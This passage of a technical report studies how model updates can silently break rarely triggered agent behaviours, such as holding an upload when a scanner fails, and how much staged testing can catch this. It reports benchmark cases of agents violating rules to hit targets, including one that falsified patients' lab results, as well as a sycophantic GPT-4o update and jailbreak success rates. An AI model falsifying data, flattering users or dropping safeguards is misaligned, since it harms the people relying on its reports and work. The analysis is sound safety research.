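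The new version also did worse on some of the questions that the old version had answered best. Cacioli set aside questions that both versions always got right or always got wrong. Llama 3 had answered 187 of the remaining questions correctly at least 80 percent of the time, and the new version did reliably worse on 105 of these and reliably better on none. Including the questions that both versions always got right, the new version did worse on about 15 to 20 percent of the questions Llama 3 had answered best, compared with at least 32 percent of the questions of middling difficulty.

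An approved branch resembles the high-scoring questions, because the reviewer approved it after seeing the old version carry it out well. Part of the decline would have happened even without an update, because some questions scored high partly by luck in the first 10 answers and would have scored lower in a second set of 10. The same would happen to a branch the reviewer approved after a few lucky runs.

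The percentages are less certain than they look. The paper's formula counts a change of 2 answers in 10 as reliable. But if two versions each have a 50 percent chance of answering a question correctly, luck alone will produce a change at least that big about half the time.

The Llama counts are also inconsistent. The percentages for the full test work out to 220 questions that improved and 206 that got worse, but the breakdown of the 952 questions on which Cacioli could measure a change gives 321 and 270. The lower counts are probably right, because the higher ones would require more medium-difficulty questions to have changed than there were.

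This matters for Cacioli's check against chance, which shuffled the version labels 1,000 times and counted the apparent changes in each direction. In 95 percent of shuffles, the count for either direction was no higher than 229 for Llama and 299 for Qwen. Only Llama's higher counts exceed its cutoff. Qwen's 306 improvements barely exceed its cutoff, and its 254 deteriorations fall within the range that shuffling could produce. The cutoffs are what you would get by randomly swapping the two versions' labels on each changed question. Swapping alters the direction of the changes but not their number, so the check can't show whether the changes themselves are real. Comparing each version with itself would be a better test.

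The size of the changes is stronger evidence. By chance alone, at most about 12 percent of questions would shift by 4 or more answers in 10. Among the questions on which Cacioli could measure a change, about 32 percent shifted that much for Llama and about 72 percent for Qwen. Chance can't explain most of these shifts, so both updates changed many answers in both directions.

It's unclear how far this carries over to a modern agent. The study covers only two updates, its models have only 7 or 8 billion weights, and its multiple-choice questions don't involve tools. Cacioli also worked alone, and nobody has yet repeated the study on larger models.

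### Newer agents under pressure

Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to the upload branch in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*. They gave agents 40 simulated jobs in which following the rules could mean missing a target. In one job, the agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 patients in the database qualified. An agent running on Minimax-M2.7 rewrote the lab results of the other 25 and called this a data correction. An upload agent faces a similar conflict when the scanner is down and its user wants the file sent.

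Each job came in two versions, one that ordered the agent to reach the target and one that only made the target attractive. A panel of AI models scored each run from 0 to 5, and a median score of 3 or more counted as misconduct. The researchers ran the same jobs on older and newer models from nine product families.

| Family | Versions | Misconduct rate | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
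| Grok | 4.1 to 4.20 | 40.0% to 62.8% | +22.8 (+11.3 to +34.8) |
| GPT | 5.1 to 5.5 | 6.3% to 21.2% | +14.9 (+4.9 to +26.2) |
| Qwen, small | 3-30B to 3.6-27B | 39.2% to 43.8% | +4.5 (−11.8 to +21.2) |
| Kimi K2 | 0905 to 2.6 | 32.5% to 33.8% | +1.2 (−11.2 to +15.0) |
| Claude Opus | 4.5 to 4.7 | 1.3% to 0.0% | −1.3 (−3.9 to 0.0) |
| GLM | 4.6 to 5.1 | 30.4% to 25.0% | −5.4 (−20.0 to +9.3) |
| Minimax M | 2 to 2.7 | 42.5% to 35.9% | −6.6 (−15.0 to +1.8) |
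| Qwen, large | 3-Max to 3.6-Max-Preview | 35.4% to 28.8% | −6.7 (−22.3 to +9.6) |
| Gemini Pro | 3.0 to 3.1 | 55.6% to 43.8% | −11.8 (−26.0 to +2.3) |

Only the increases for Grok and GPT are clearly larger than chance would explain. The other seven intervals include zero, but most are too wide to show stability. Gemini's misconduct rate, for example, might have fallen by as much as 26 points or risen by as much as 2. The average severity of what agents did fell by more than chance would explain for GLM, Minimax and Gemini, so some updates probably did make agents safer.

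The benchmark shows that choosing the newer model isn't a safe rule. It doesn't measure general ability, so it can't show that GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.20 got better on average while getting worse on it. Li and colleagues ran each version of each job only once per model, with randomness turned down as far as possible, and no person checked the AI judges' scores. Li and colleagues say their rates apply to these invented jobs and don't estimate how often deployed agents misbehave.

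Even an average misconduct rate is weak evidence about any one job. In two of the 40 jobs, the agent had to check experimental data against statistical thresholds and write a report. Agents misbehaved in 66.7 percent of runs when the report was for a journal submission, but in only 4.5 percent when it was for a grant renewal. If such a small difference in setting matters this much, the upload company can't infer how its own branch will behave from a low misconduct rate on somebody else's jobs.

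### Different changes for text and images

An update can also affect the same request differently depending on whether it uses an image or only text. Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, tested four models and their successors with 726 prompts designed to get harmful answers. Half the prompts used an image, and each of these had a text-only equivalent. People rated how harmful the answers were. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

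| Older model to newer model | With images | Text only | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to GPT-5 | 9% to 27% | 30% to 26% | 19% to 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 4.5 | 5% to 19% | 12% to 20% | 9% to 19% |
| Pixtral 12B to Pixtral Large | 61% to 50% | 63% to 60% | 62% to 55% |
| Qwen VL Plus to Qwen Omni | 47% to 35% | 31% to 33% | 39% to 34% |

A company that tested GPT-5 only with text would have concluded that it resisted attacks slightly better than GPT-4o, even though attacks with images had become three times as successful. Qwen's overall attack success rate fell although its rate for text rose by 2 points, which may be noise. Staged runs of the upload agent should therefore present the scanner's failure in the form the agent will receive in service. If the scanner reports some errors in a screenshot or a scanned page, text messages alone won't test the branch.

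The paper's main text gives different success rates for GPT-4o, 6.7 percent with images and 4.3 percent with text, which would mean that both kinds of attack became more successful. The table's figures are probably the right ones, because they agree with the changes that Ford and colleagues report elsewhere in the paper. Seventeen raters assessed the older models and 12 assessed the newer ones, so some of the differences may come from the raters. The newer GPT and Claude models refused outright less often, which might explain part of their higher rates.

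### Why model families can still look stable

*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) is the main evidence on the other side. Al Hasan and Biswas tested 21 open-weight models and found that refusal behavior was more stable within a model family than across families. Llama models from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, for example, almost never complied with hateful prompts, and Qwen models rarely refused harmless ones in any generation tested. They suggest that each developer's approach to safety training carries over from one generation to the next.

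The difference between families wasn't statistically significant with so few generations per family (p = 0.07 for refusing harmless prompts and 0.14 for complying with harmful ones). The detailed results also include some large changes within families. On harmless prompts from a set about demographic groups, Llama 2 refused 6.6 percent, Llama 3 17.1 percent and Llama 3.1 8.6 percent. The paper's main text compares only Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, which makes Llama look steadier than it was. On a set of harmless prompts that sound risky, refusals fell from 11.1 percent for Llama 3 to 3.7 percent for Llama 3.1.

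Families can be stable in this sense even when individual behaviors change a lot. On the prompts that sound risky, refusal rates across all 21 models ranged from under 1 percent to 40.7 percent. A fall from 11.1 to 3.7 percent is small by comparison, and Llama 3.1 still refused more often than Qwen 2.5, which refused 0.8 percent. But it still means that at least 7 in every 100 of these prompts got a different kind of response from the new version. Even if the rate had stayed at 11.1 percent, the two versions might have refused different prompts, just as the small average gains Cacioli reported included many larger changes.

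This evidence gives the upload company a reason to stay within one product line, as the sample plan for advance approval requires, because the next version will probably have the same broad tendencies. But it doesn't justify skipping the staged runs, because a family's tendency is an average. One safety score also can't replace another. Across the 21 models, the rate of refusing harmless prompts had almost no correlation with the rate of complying with harmful ones (−0.03).

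### An update that users preferred

All of these researchers tested models that were already on the market. Providers run many more tests before a release, but those tests can still miss a serious decline. For example, an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI finished releasing in ChatGPT on April 25, 2025 made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

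OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed review. The new version generally did well on offline evaluations, which score a model on fixed sets of tasks such as math, coding and chat. Users in a small trial also seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release focused mostly on direct harm by malicious users. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI was researching related problems. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the trial users had responded well.

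OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial when tested separately. One trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

The fault may even have caused the good ratings, because people often like being agreed with. Similarly, if the company judges an upload agent by how many files arrive, a version that gets around a broken scanner will score better than one that holds the file. In Ma and colleagues' fault-recovery experiments, the agent still completed its task in 39 of the 50 runs in which it dropped a protection. A new version might therefore have a better average partly because it ignores the branch.

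OpenAI recognized the problem after two days of monitoring, changed the model's instructions that Sunday night and began restoring the old version on Monday. It could react quickly because ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users and the fault appeared in ordinary conversations. The upload company would process 2,000 files in two days, with only an 18 percent chance of a scanner failure among them.

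OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let testers' doubts block a release even when the numbers look good. The upload company could give the same power to the person who reads the records of its staged runs.

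## Which cases an update changes, and whether that can be predicted or prevented

The upload company could spend less time reading the records of staged runs if it knew in advance which behaviors an update was likely to change. Changes to rare behaviors stay hidden longer because those behaviors occur less often. Only experiments can settle whether updates also change rare behaviors more than common ones.

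### How long a broken branch stays hidden

Suppose an agent runs n times a day and a share t of those runs triggers the branch. The branch's conditional failure rate, f, is the share of runs in which it goes wrong, counting only runs in which its trigger occurred. The average wait for the first failure is then

T = 1 / (n × t × f) days

For the upload agent, n is 1,000 and t is 1 in 10,000, so T is 10 divided by f.

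| Conditional failure rate | Average wait for the first failure | Chance of no failure in three months | Chance of no failure in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 days | 17% | under 0.1% |
| 5% | 200 days | 64% | 16% |
| 1% | 1,000 days | 91% | 69% |

If the new version mishandled 1 percent of ordinary uploads instead, the company could expect ten failures on the first day. The fault in the branch takes 10,000 times as long to appear because only one run in 10,000 can reveal it. This would be true even if updates broke common and rare behaviors equally often.

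Many versions don't stay in service for 1,000 days. Even over the GPT-4o snapshot's 29 months, a 1 percent fault in this branch would have had about a 41 percent chance of never appearing. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, list six open-weight models whose successors came two to nine months later. A company that switched at every release could replace a faulty version without ever seeing the fault, and it wouldn't know the new version's faults either.

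Outages make large faults take longer to find. If the scanner fails for twenty runs in a row about every 200 days, a version with a 20 percent fault will almost certainly fail during the first outage, but the company has to wait about 200 days for that outage, instead of 50 days for a first failure. All these figures assume that somebody notices the first failure. If the agent holds a file and doesn't tell the owner, it may take several failures before anyone complains.

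### What "rare" can mean

Whether updates change rare behaviors more than common ones depends partly on why they are rare. This company sees only about three scanner failures a month, but the model has probably learned from many similar failures in training, because failed tool calls and timeouts are common in software. Responding to a plain error from the scanner isn't especially hard, though interpreting a half-finished report might be. Providers may test how models handle failing tools, since researchers have built benchmarks for this, but few are likely to test whether a model holds a file until its owner answers.

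Only rarity in use affects the wait in the formula above. The other three properties could affect how much an update changes the branch, and most of the available research is about them.

### Models that agree until something unusual happens

A rarely tested behavior can change because ordinary tests don't determine what it should be. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training process underspecified if it could produce many different models that do equally well on ordinary test data, drawn in the same way as the training data. They compare this to a set of equations with more unknowns than independent equations, which has many solutions. If developers choose a model only by its ordinary test score, they get an arbitrary one of these models.

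Suppose one version of the upload agent has learned to upload a file only if it has a clean report, and another has learned to upload a file unless it has a bad report. The two versions act the same way whenever the scanner works, so a test on thousands of ordinary uploads couldn't reveal the difference. When the scanner returns nothing, the first version holds the file and the second uploads it.

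D'Amour and colleagues looked for this problem in production-grade systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language and health records. They retrained the systems while varying choices that shouldn't matter, such as the random seed (which determines, among other things, a model's starting weights). They then stress-tested the resulting models on particular subgroups, on data that differed from the training data, or on inputs changed in one specific way. In every application, models that scored nearly the same on ordinary tests behaved differently on the stress tests.

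When training is underspecified, one model may learn a sound rule and the next a shortcut, even if the developers changed very little. Evidence from the old version is therefore less useful for judging the new one. This differs from a better-known problem, in which the training data rewards a shortcut, so retraining would probably produce the same fault again. D'Amour and colleagues give the example of a skin-cancer detector that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious lesions.

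This explains how unusual cases can change, but it doesn't show that they change more than ordinary ones, which also change. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) compared two copies of an image classifier trained on the same data from different starting weights. Both were 78.3 percent accurate, but they gave different answers on 10.4 percent of ordinary test images. A provider could reduce underspecification for a particular case by including it in training. If the training data contained many failed scans with the right response, the rule that uploads a file unless there is a bad report would no longer score well.

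### What compressed models lose first

Research on compression gives more direct evidence about which cases a model handles worse after it changes. Developers compress models to reduce the memory and computation they need, either by setting some weights to zero (pruning) or by storing the weights less precisely (quantization). In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019), Hooker, Courville and colleagues trained 30 image classifiers at each level of pruning. They then compared the pruned models' most common label for each image with the unpruned models' most common label.

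On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 categories, removing 90 percent of the models' weights reduced average accuracy from 76.7 to 72.6 percent. The label the models usually gave changed on about 10 percent of the images. These images were already difficult, since a model with all its weights labeled only 39.8 percent of a sample of them correctly.

Hooker and colleagues then asked 85 people to describe 1,230 images without knowing which ones compression had affected. Participants found several objects in 59 percent of the affected images and 40 percent of the others. They said 44 percent of the affected images required a choice between very similar categories, compared with 9 percent of the others. They also judged the official label wrong or inadequate for 20 percent of the affected images and 9 percent of the others. Many of the changes therefore happened where the right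 answer was already unclear.

Some of the changes may be noise. Storing the weights in a shorter number format reduced accuracy by only 0.03 points, yet the usual label changed on about 4 percent of images. Hooker and colleagues counted the categories whose accuracy changed significantly relative to the average. With their cutoff, chance alone would flag about 50 of the 1,000 categories. They found 68 after removing 30 percent of the weights, which is only slightly more. After removing 90 percent, they found 637, which chance can't explain.

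Khalid, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability*, measured a label's rarity by its number of training images. In their chest X-ray dataset, the most common label had 44,625 training images and the rarest had 88. In their skin image dataset, the numbers were 10,944 and 203. They pruned two kinds of classifier with four methods, removing up to 95 percent of the weights, and repeated each experiment three times.

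With all four pruning methods, rarer conditions generally lost accuracy sooner and lost more of it, though some conditions didn't fit the pattern and the size of the effect varied by method. Khalid and colleagues hypothesize that a model learns several overlapping ways to recognize a common disease but relies on fewer for a rare one, so removing weights at random or by a general rule is more likely to damage its ability to recognize the rare one. The rarest X-ray condition in the test set had only 55 images, so measurements for individual rare conditions are rough.

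Compression differs from a version update because pruning only removes weights, whereas a provider may train a new version on more data or give it more weights, which could improve how it handles rare cases. Both studies also used image classifiers, which choose from fixed labels and don't carry out plans. The results are probably most relevant when a company replaces a model with a smaller or compressed one.

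*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment closer to a language model update. The researchers trained models on text generated from an artificial grammar, then continued training on text generated with some of the grammar's rules removed. The models quickly stopped showing the behavior that depended on those rules, but the internal representations behind it lasted much longer. A branch could likewise fade if a provider's later training contained no examples of it, even if the model was still able to carry it out.

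This experiment compares training that includes a rule with training that leaves it out, so it doesn't show whether frequency matters. To test that, researchers could teach copies of one model the same branch, varying how common its trigger is, then update all the copies in the same way and compare how often the branch breaks. No published study seems to have done this, so the claim that updates change rare branches more than common ones is plausible but hasn't been shown directly.

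### Negative flips in six language model updates

A negative flip is a case that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. Sheng and Lu define the negative flip rate as the share of the old version's correct cases that the new version loses:

NFR = Pr[new version wrong | old version right]

Yan and colleagues, who used the term earlier for image classifiers, divide by all cases instead. If the old version gets 70 of 100 cases right and the new one gets 7 of those wrong, the rate is 10 percent by Sheng and Lu's definition and 7 percent by Yan's. Sheng and Lu's definition suits an approved branch better, because the reviewer approved what she saw the old version do correctly.

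Sheng and Lu studied five model updates (Qwen2 to 2.5, Qwen2.5 to 3, Llama 3 to 3.1, Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 and Gemma 1.1 to 2). They treated a sixth, from Llama 2 to Llama 3, as a special case because the new model was much stronger. They used two sets of multiple-choice questions (MMLU-Pro and GPQA), two of math problems (GSM8K and MATH) and two of programming tasks (HumanEval and MBPP). Each version answered each question once, always choosing the most probable next token, so repeating the test should give the same answers.

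The table shows the lowest and highest results for the five main updates. The last column shows how well the old version's low confidence predicted which cases would flip.

| Benchmark | Negative flip rate | AUROC of low confidence in the old version |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 24.7% to 29.3% | 0.74 to 0.84 |
| GPQA | 29.4% to 47.2% | 0.65 to 0.75 |
| GSM8K | 2.6% to 23.6% | 0.54 to 0.68 |
| MATH | 5.2% to 55.2% | 0.55 to 0.70 |
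| HumanEval | 10.4% to 25.4% | 0.44 to 0.64 |
| MBPP | 10.1% to 14.0% | 0.48 to 0.70 |

Flips were common even when the new version was better overall. Gemma 2 scored 14.2 points higher than its predecessor on MMLU-Pro but got wrong almost a quarter of the questions its predecessor had answered correctly. Mistral's new version failed 248 of the 449 MATH problems the old one had solved, though its accuracy rose by 1.8 points.

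Some of these losses probably reflect luck in the old version's results. The models' accuracy on GPQA was close to the 25 percent expected from guessing, so many of the old version's correct answers were probably lucky. One answer per question also isn't enough to tell whether the old version would usually have been right, so Cacioli sampled ten. If the old version handled a branch correctly in 30 staged runs, that success is less likely to be luck, and the rates in the table may overstate the branch's risk.

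### Warning signs before a case flips

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a warning signal ranks cases by risk. It is the chance that the signal gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen case that flipped than to a randomly chosen case that stayed correct. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect signal scores 1. A score below 0.5 means the signal more often gives the higher risk to the case that stayed correct.

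On MMLU-Pro, the old version's confidence was useful for predicting which cases would flip. An AUROC of 0.8 means that, if one flipped case is paired with one that didn't flip, the flipped case gets the higher risk four times out of five. But for the update from Llama 2 to Llama 3, the AUROC on MMLU-Pro was 0.30, so the new version was more likely to lose answers in which the old version had high confidence. On HumanEval, confidence predicted flips hardly better than chance. Each HumanEval result is based on only 10 to 17 flips and could easily be off by 0.15, but the other programming and math results were also mostly weaker than those for multiple-choice questions.

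Sheng and Lu suggest that the difference comes from how a model produces its answer. A multiple-choice answer depends on one decision, so the model's confidence in that decision covers most of what can go wrong. A mistake on any line can make a program fail, even if the model was confident about nearly all the lines. They haven't tested this explanation. If it's right, the upload branch resembles a program more than a multiple-choice question, because the agent has to retry, hold the file and tell the owner, and can fail at any of these steps. The company then couldn't skip testing the branch just because the old version had handled it confidently.

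The study also compared other signals. Some came from one version, such as the gap between its two highest-scoring options or how widely it spread its attention over the question. Others compared the two versions. Likelihood drift measures how much the probability of a piece of text differs between the versions. Token-level divergence compares their probabilities for each possible next piece of text. Representation drift compares the numbers inside the two models as they process the same text.

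The researchers tested whether other signals improved on predictions made from the new version's confidence alone. They fitted a simple statistical model to part of the data and checked its predictions on the rest, first using only confidence and then adding one other signal. On multiple-choice questions and the easier math problems, confidence alone was usually enough. On MATH, likelihood drift and token-level divergence helped consistently in three of the five updates, and they also helped most often on programming tasks. No signal was best everywhere, and combining signals rarely did better than using the best one.

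One measure compared the probabilities that the two versions gave to the answer options, but it mostly detects that the answer has changed, which the company could see by comparing the two answers. Its scores on MMLU-Pro were near-perfect, between 0.94 and 1.00, because when the old version chose the right option, any different choice by the new version is wrong.

These results also depend on knowing which cases the old version got right, and in deployment nobody has checked most answers. When Sheng and Lu included all the questions, the AUROC of the new version's confidence on MMLU-Pro fell from 0.82–0.85 to 0.59–0.63, probably because low confidence also picks out questions that both versions get wrong. Some comparisons between versions held up better. For the update from Qwen2 to Qwen2.5, the AUROC of likelihood drift on HumanEval fell only from 0.80 to 0.76.

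A company that uses Claude or GPT models can't calculate most of these signals, because they require internal data that providers don't expose. The models in the study had only 7 to 9 billion parameters and answered without a reasoning phase. A company running its own open-weight models could use the signals to decide which staged runs to read first. It shouldn't use them to decide which branches to test, because even a signal with an AUROC of 0.8 ranks the wrong case first in one of every five pairs.

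### Sending risky requests to the old version

Sheng and Lu also tried using the signals in service. They sent the 10 percent of requests that looked riskiest to the old version and the rest to the new one, then counted how many flips this repaired. It can also lose correct answers, because the old version gets some of those requests wrong. They highlight three cases:

| Update and benchmark | Flips repaired using a comparison of versions | Flips repaired using the new version's confidence | Change in accuracy using the comparison |
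|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 to 2.5, GSM8K | 26.7% | 40.0% | −0.3 points |
| Llama 3 to 3.1, MBPP | 30.8% | 15.4% | 0.0 points |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2, HumanEval | 29.4% | 0.0% | +1.8 points |

Choosing requests at random would have repaired about 10 percent of the flips. Only the Gemma case produced a clear net gain, and it was small. The old version repaired 5 of 17 flips, and accuracy rose by about three correct programs out of 164. Sheng and Lu also chose the signals after seeing the results, so a company that had to choose them beforehand would probably do worse.

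Comparing versions also requires running the old version on every request to score what the new version wrote. For an agent, the check would have to happen before each risky action, because a company can replace a wrong multiple-choice answer with the old version's but can't take back a file that the new version has already uploaded.

The upload company has a simpler option that requires no prediction. Its software can detect most scanner failures, so it could send every run with a detected failure, about three a month, to the old version. The old version would need the full record of what the new one had done so far, and testers would have to check that it could take over partway through. This would work only until the provider retired the old version, and it wouldn't help with failures the software didn't detect.

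The agent could also decline to act. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes ReFrain, a method that keeps a single model but replaces some of its answers with refusals. The researchers set the threshold for refusing by measuring how many correct answers would be lost. For the upload agent, declining would mean holding the file, so some ordinary files would arrive late.

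### Training a new version to keep old successes

Developers can also try to prevent negative flips while they train the new version. Yan and colleagues' method adds a penalty whenever the new model's output differs from the old model's:

penalty = (α + β × c) × d

Here d is the difference between the two outputs on a training example, and c is 1 if the old model got that example right and 0 if it didn't. With α set to 1 and β to 5, a difference counts six times as much on examples the old model got right. This pushes the new model to copy the old one's correct answers more than its mistakes.

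When Yan and colleagues trained the same image classifier twice without the penalty, 6.44 percent of all test images were negative flips. The penalty reduced this to 2.35 percent and raised the error rate only from 30.3 to 30.5 percent. In a test closer to a real upgrade, in which the new classifier was larger, the penalty reduced negative flips from 4.89 to 2.92 percent and raised the error rate from 25.9 to 26.5 percent. Setting β to 20 made flips slightly more common than with no penalty, so developers have to tune the method carefully.

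The penalty helped less when the new classifier also had to learn 500 new categories. In *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025) argue that adding categories shrinks the margin of the old ones, which is the gap between the score for the right category and the score for its closest rival. A slight change can then move an image into the wrong category. Their method adds points to the new categories' scores during training, so the model has to widen the old categories' margins to compensate. It removes the extra points after training, but the wider margins remain. The model also learns from both the old classifier and a separate new one, so that it doesn't sacrifice performance on the new categories. On ImageNet, flips fell from 9.15 percent to about 6 percent.

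For language models, *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) trains an adapter, a small set of additional weights that fits a model to a particular task. It starts with the adapter that the new version would use anyway and continues training it on the same task. During this training, the adapted model learns to match the new version where it predicts the next piece of text correctly, and the old version where it doesn't. This reduced negative flips by up to 40 percent, for example on a language-understanding task in the update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, though a typical update may gain less.

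Echterhoff and colleagues also want new versions to keep some of the old version's mistakes when they can't correct them, because users learn to work around familiar mistakes. For example, a file owner may have learned that a vague message from the agent means the scanner is down. If the new version writes a different vague message, the owner has to work out what that one means.

It's unclear whether any of these methods would protect a branch that the training data leaves out. All three compare the old and new models on training examples, so nothing directly penalizes a change on a missing case. The researchers measured flips on images and questions that the models hadn't trained on, so some protection extends to new examples of a familiar kind. A penalty that keeps two models similar might also help with unfamiliar situations, but none of these experiments tests that. *Robustness-Congruent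 Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) gives a reason for caution, pointing out that Yan and colleagues' method reduces ordinary flips but wasn't designed to stop a new version from becoming less robust. A new version could therefore keep the old one's correct answers and still become easier to fool.

A provider could include failed scans in its training data, but it can't cover every customer's approved branches this way. The upload company could train for its own branch if it ran an open-weight model. It would record the old version handling hundreds of staged scanner failures, remove the runs that went wrong, and train an adapter for the new version on the rest. The adapter would change the executor, so the company would still have to revalidate the branch. It would also have to keep some kinds of scanner failure out of the training data, because otherwise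 the tests couldn't show whether the new version had learned to hold a file after any scanner failure or only after the kinds it was trained on.

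## How much testing a rarely triggered branch needs

The upload company has to decide how many staged scanner failures to run, whether it trains an adapter or moves to the provider's next version. The sample plan for advance approval used 30 in each situation, a round number chosen without calculation. The right number depends mainly on how often the company can let the branch fail and how much its test situations differ from one another.

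Waiting for real failures would take too long. The scanner fails once in 10,000 runs, so seeing 300 failures would take about 3 million uploads, or more than eight years at 1,000 a day. If testers make the scanner fail on purpose, they need only 300 runs.

Staging works because it measures the conditional failure rate, f, directly. The company already knows from the scanner's log how often the trigger occurs, so it can learn as much from 300 staged runs without a mistake as from 3 million ordinary uploads without one, provided the staged failures resemble real ones.

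### What a clean set of runs rules out

Suppose the branch fails with probability f in each staged run, and the runs are independent. The chance that all n runs succeed is (1 − f)^n. Setting this chance to 5 percent and solving for f gives the highest failure rate that a clean result leaves plausible:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

If the true rate were higher than this, fewer than 5 percent of such tests would come out clean.

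| Runs, all successful | Upper bound on the failure rate | Chance that a branch failing 1% of the time passes them all |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 74% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 37% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | under 0.1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | under 0.1% |

A branch that passes all 30 runs could therefore still fail almost one time in ten. The sample plan also accepted one miss in 30, which could mean a true failure rate as high as 15 percent. The plan is good at catching large faults, such as the version that told the owner in only 21 of 30 runs, but it would let many smaller ones through.

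How low the bound should be depends on how often the trigger occurs and how much harm a mistake does. For the upload agent, a 1 percent fault rate causes one mistake in 1,000 days on average, while a branch that runs 100 times a day would go wrong about once a day at the same rate. A rare branch can therefore need less testing than a common one when the harm per mistake is the same. The company could probably accept one mistake in 1,000 days if it only means that an owner hears about a file late, but that may be too often if a confidential file leaves the company. The company could then do 3,000 staged runs to get the bound down to 0.1 percent, but blocking the upload in software would probably be cheaper.

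Testers also need to decide beforehand what happens if a run fails. One failure in 473 runs gives the same 1 percent bound as none in 300. But starting with 300 runs and adding the other 173 only if one fails gives a bad version two chances to pass. Under that rule, a branch that fails 1 percent of the time would pass about 7.5 percent of the time, instead of 5 percent.

### Comparing two versions takes more runs

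Showing that the new version is worse than the old one is harder than showing that it meets a fixed limit, because both failure rates are uncertain. For rates a and b, the usual approximation for the number of runs per version is

n = 7.85 × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] / (a − b)²

The factor 7.85 corresponds to an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference (the test's power) in a two-sided test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate. Telling a 1 percent failure rate from a 3 percent one takes about 765 runs per version, or 1,530 in total. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) gives a similar example from safety testing, where telling a 0.4 percent rate of misaligned answers from a 0.9 percent rate takes about 4,000 independent replies from each model.

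The company can avoid most of these runs by judging the new version against a fixed limit on its failure rate. A hundred runs without a failure bound that rate at 3 percent, regardless of how the old version performed. The old version still needs some runs to check that the test is fair, but fewer than 765.

### Why repeats of one situation count for less

The calculations so far assume independent runs. Suppose instead that testers write 30 scanner failures and run each one ten times. If the new version misreads one particular error message, it will probably misread it in most of the ten runs, so the later repeats add little information. Statisticians describe this with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if the runs within a situation are independent and 1 if they always end the same way. With N runs in total and m runs per situation, the number of independent runs they are worth is

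N / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

If ρ is 0.5, the 300 runs are equivalent to 300 / 5.5, or about 55, independent runs. If none of them fail, the failure rate is then bounded at roughly 5 percent instead of 1 percent. More repeats hardly help, because with this correlation, 30 situations can never be equivalent to more than 60 independent runs. Testers would do better to write 300 different situations and run each one once.

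Nobody has measured ρ for a contingency branch, but related evidence suggests it isn't small. Kaplan asked models the same questions in six wordings and found that the correlation between their answers multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three. Ma, Yang and Kästner also found that most of the regressions in comment labeling gave the same result in every repeat.

Small changes in wording can also greatly change how often a model gives a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a language model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to trick the models that would answer them. They estimated that the model Phi-4 would give a harmful answer to one question on spreading xenophobic attitudes about once in a million tries, but 19 percent of the time for the rewording that drew harmful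 answers most often. A typical rewording would change the rate less. Still, a branch could be very reliable with one error message and unreliable with another that means the same thing.

Repeats are useful for finding failures that depend on chance rather than on the situation. Angell and colleagues gave five models 313 harmful requests. When each model answered once, always choosing its most probable next token, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B each gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of the requests. After 10,000 random samples per request, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74.0 percent of them and Qwen to 63.9 percent. Two versions that look identical in one run per situation may therefore differ in how often they fail by chance. A large, varied set of staged runs covers both kinds of failure, but repeats are better at telling them apart.

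### False alarms across fifty branches

A company with 50 contingency branches might compare the old and new versions on each one and investigate any difference that is significant at the 5 percent level. Even if the update changed nothing, the company should expect 2.5 false alarms on average. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95^50, or 92 percent.

The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 percent significance level by the number of tests. Each branch then has to reach the 0.1 percent level, which brings the chance of any false alarm back to about 5 percent. This also makes each test less sensitive, so the company would need about 1,660 runs per version for each branch, more than twice as many as before, to keep an 80 percent chance of telling a 1 percent failure rate from a 3 percent one.

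Combining all 50 branches into a single score would avoid the problem but could hide a broken branch. In a preliminary run, Kaplan trained a model on harmful medical advice and tested it on seven dimensions of behavior. The overall score barely changed, but the share of acceptable answers fell by about 18 points on questions about whether the model would seek extra resources or access for itself.

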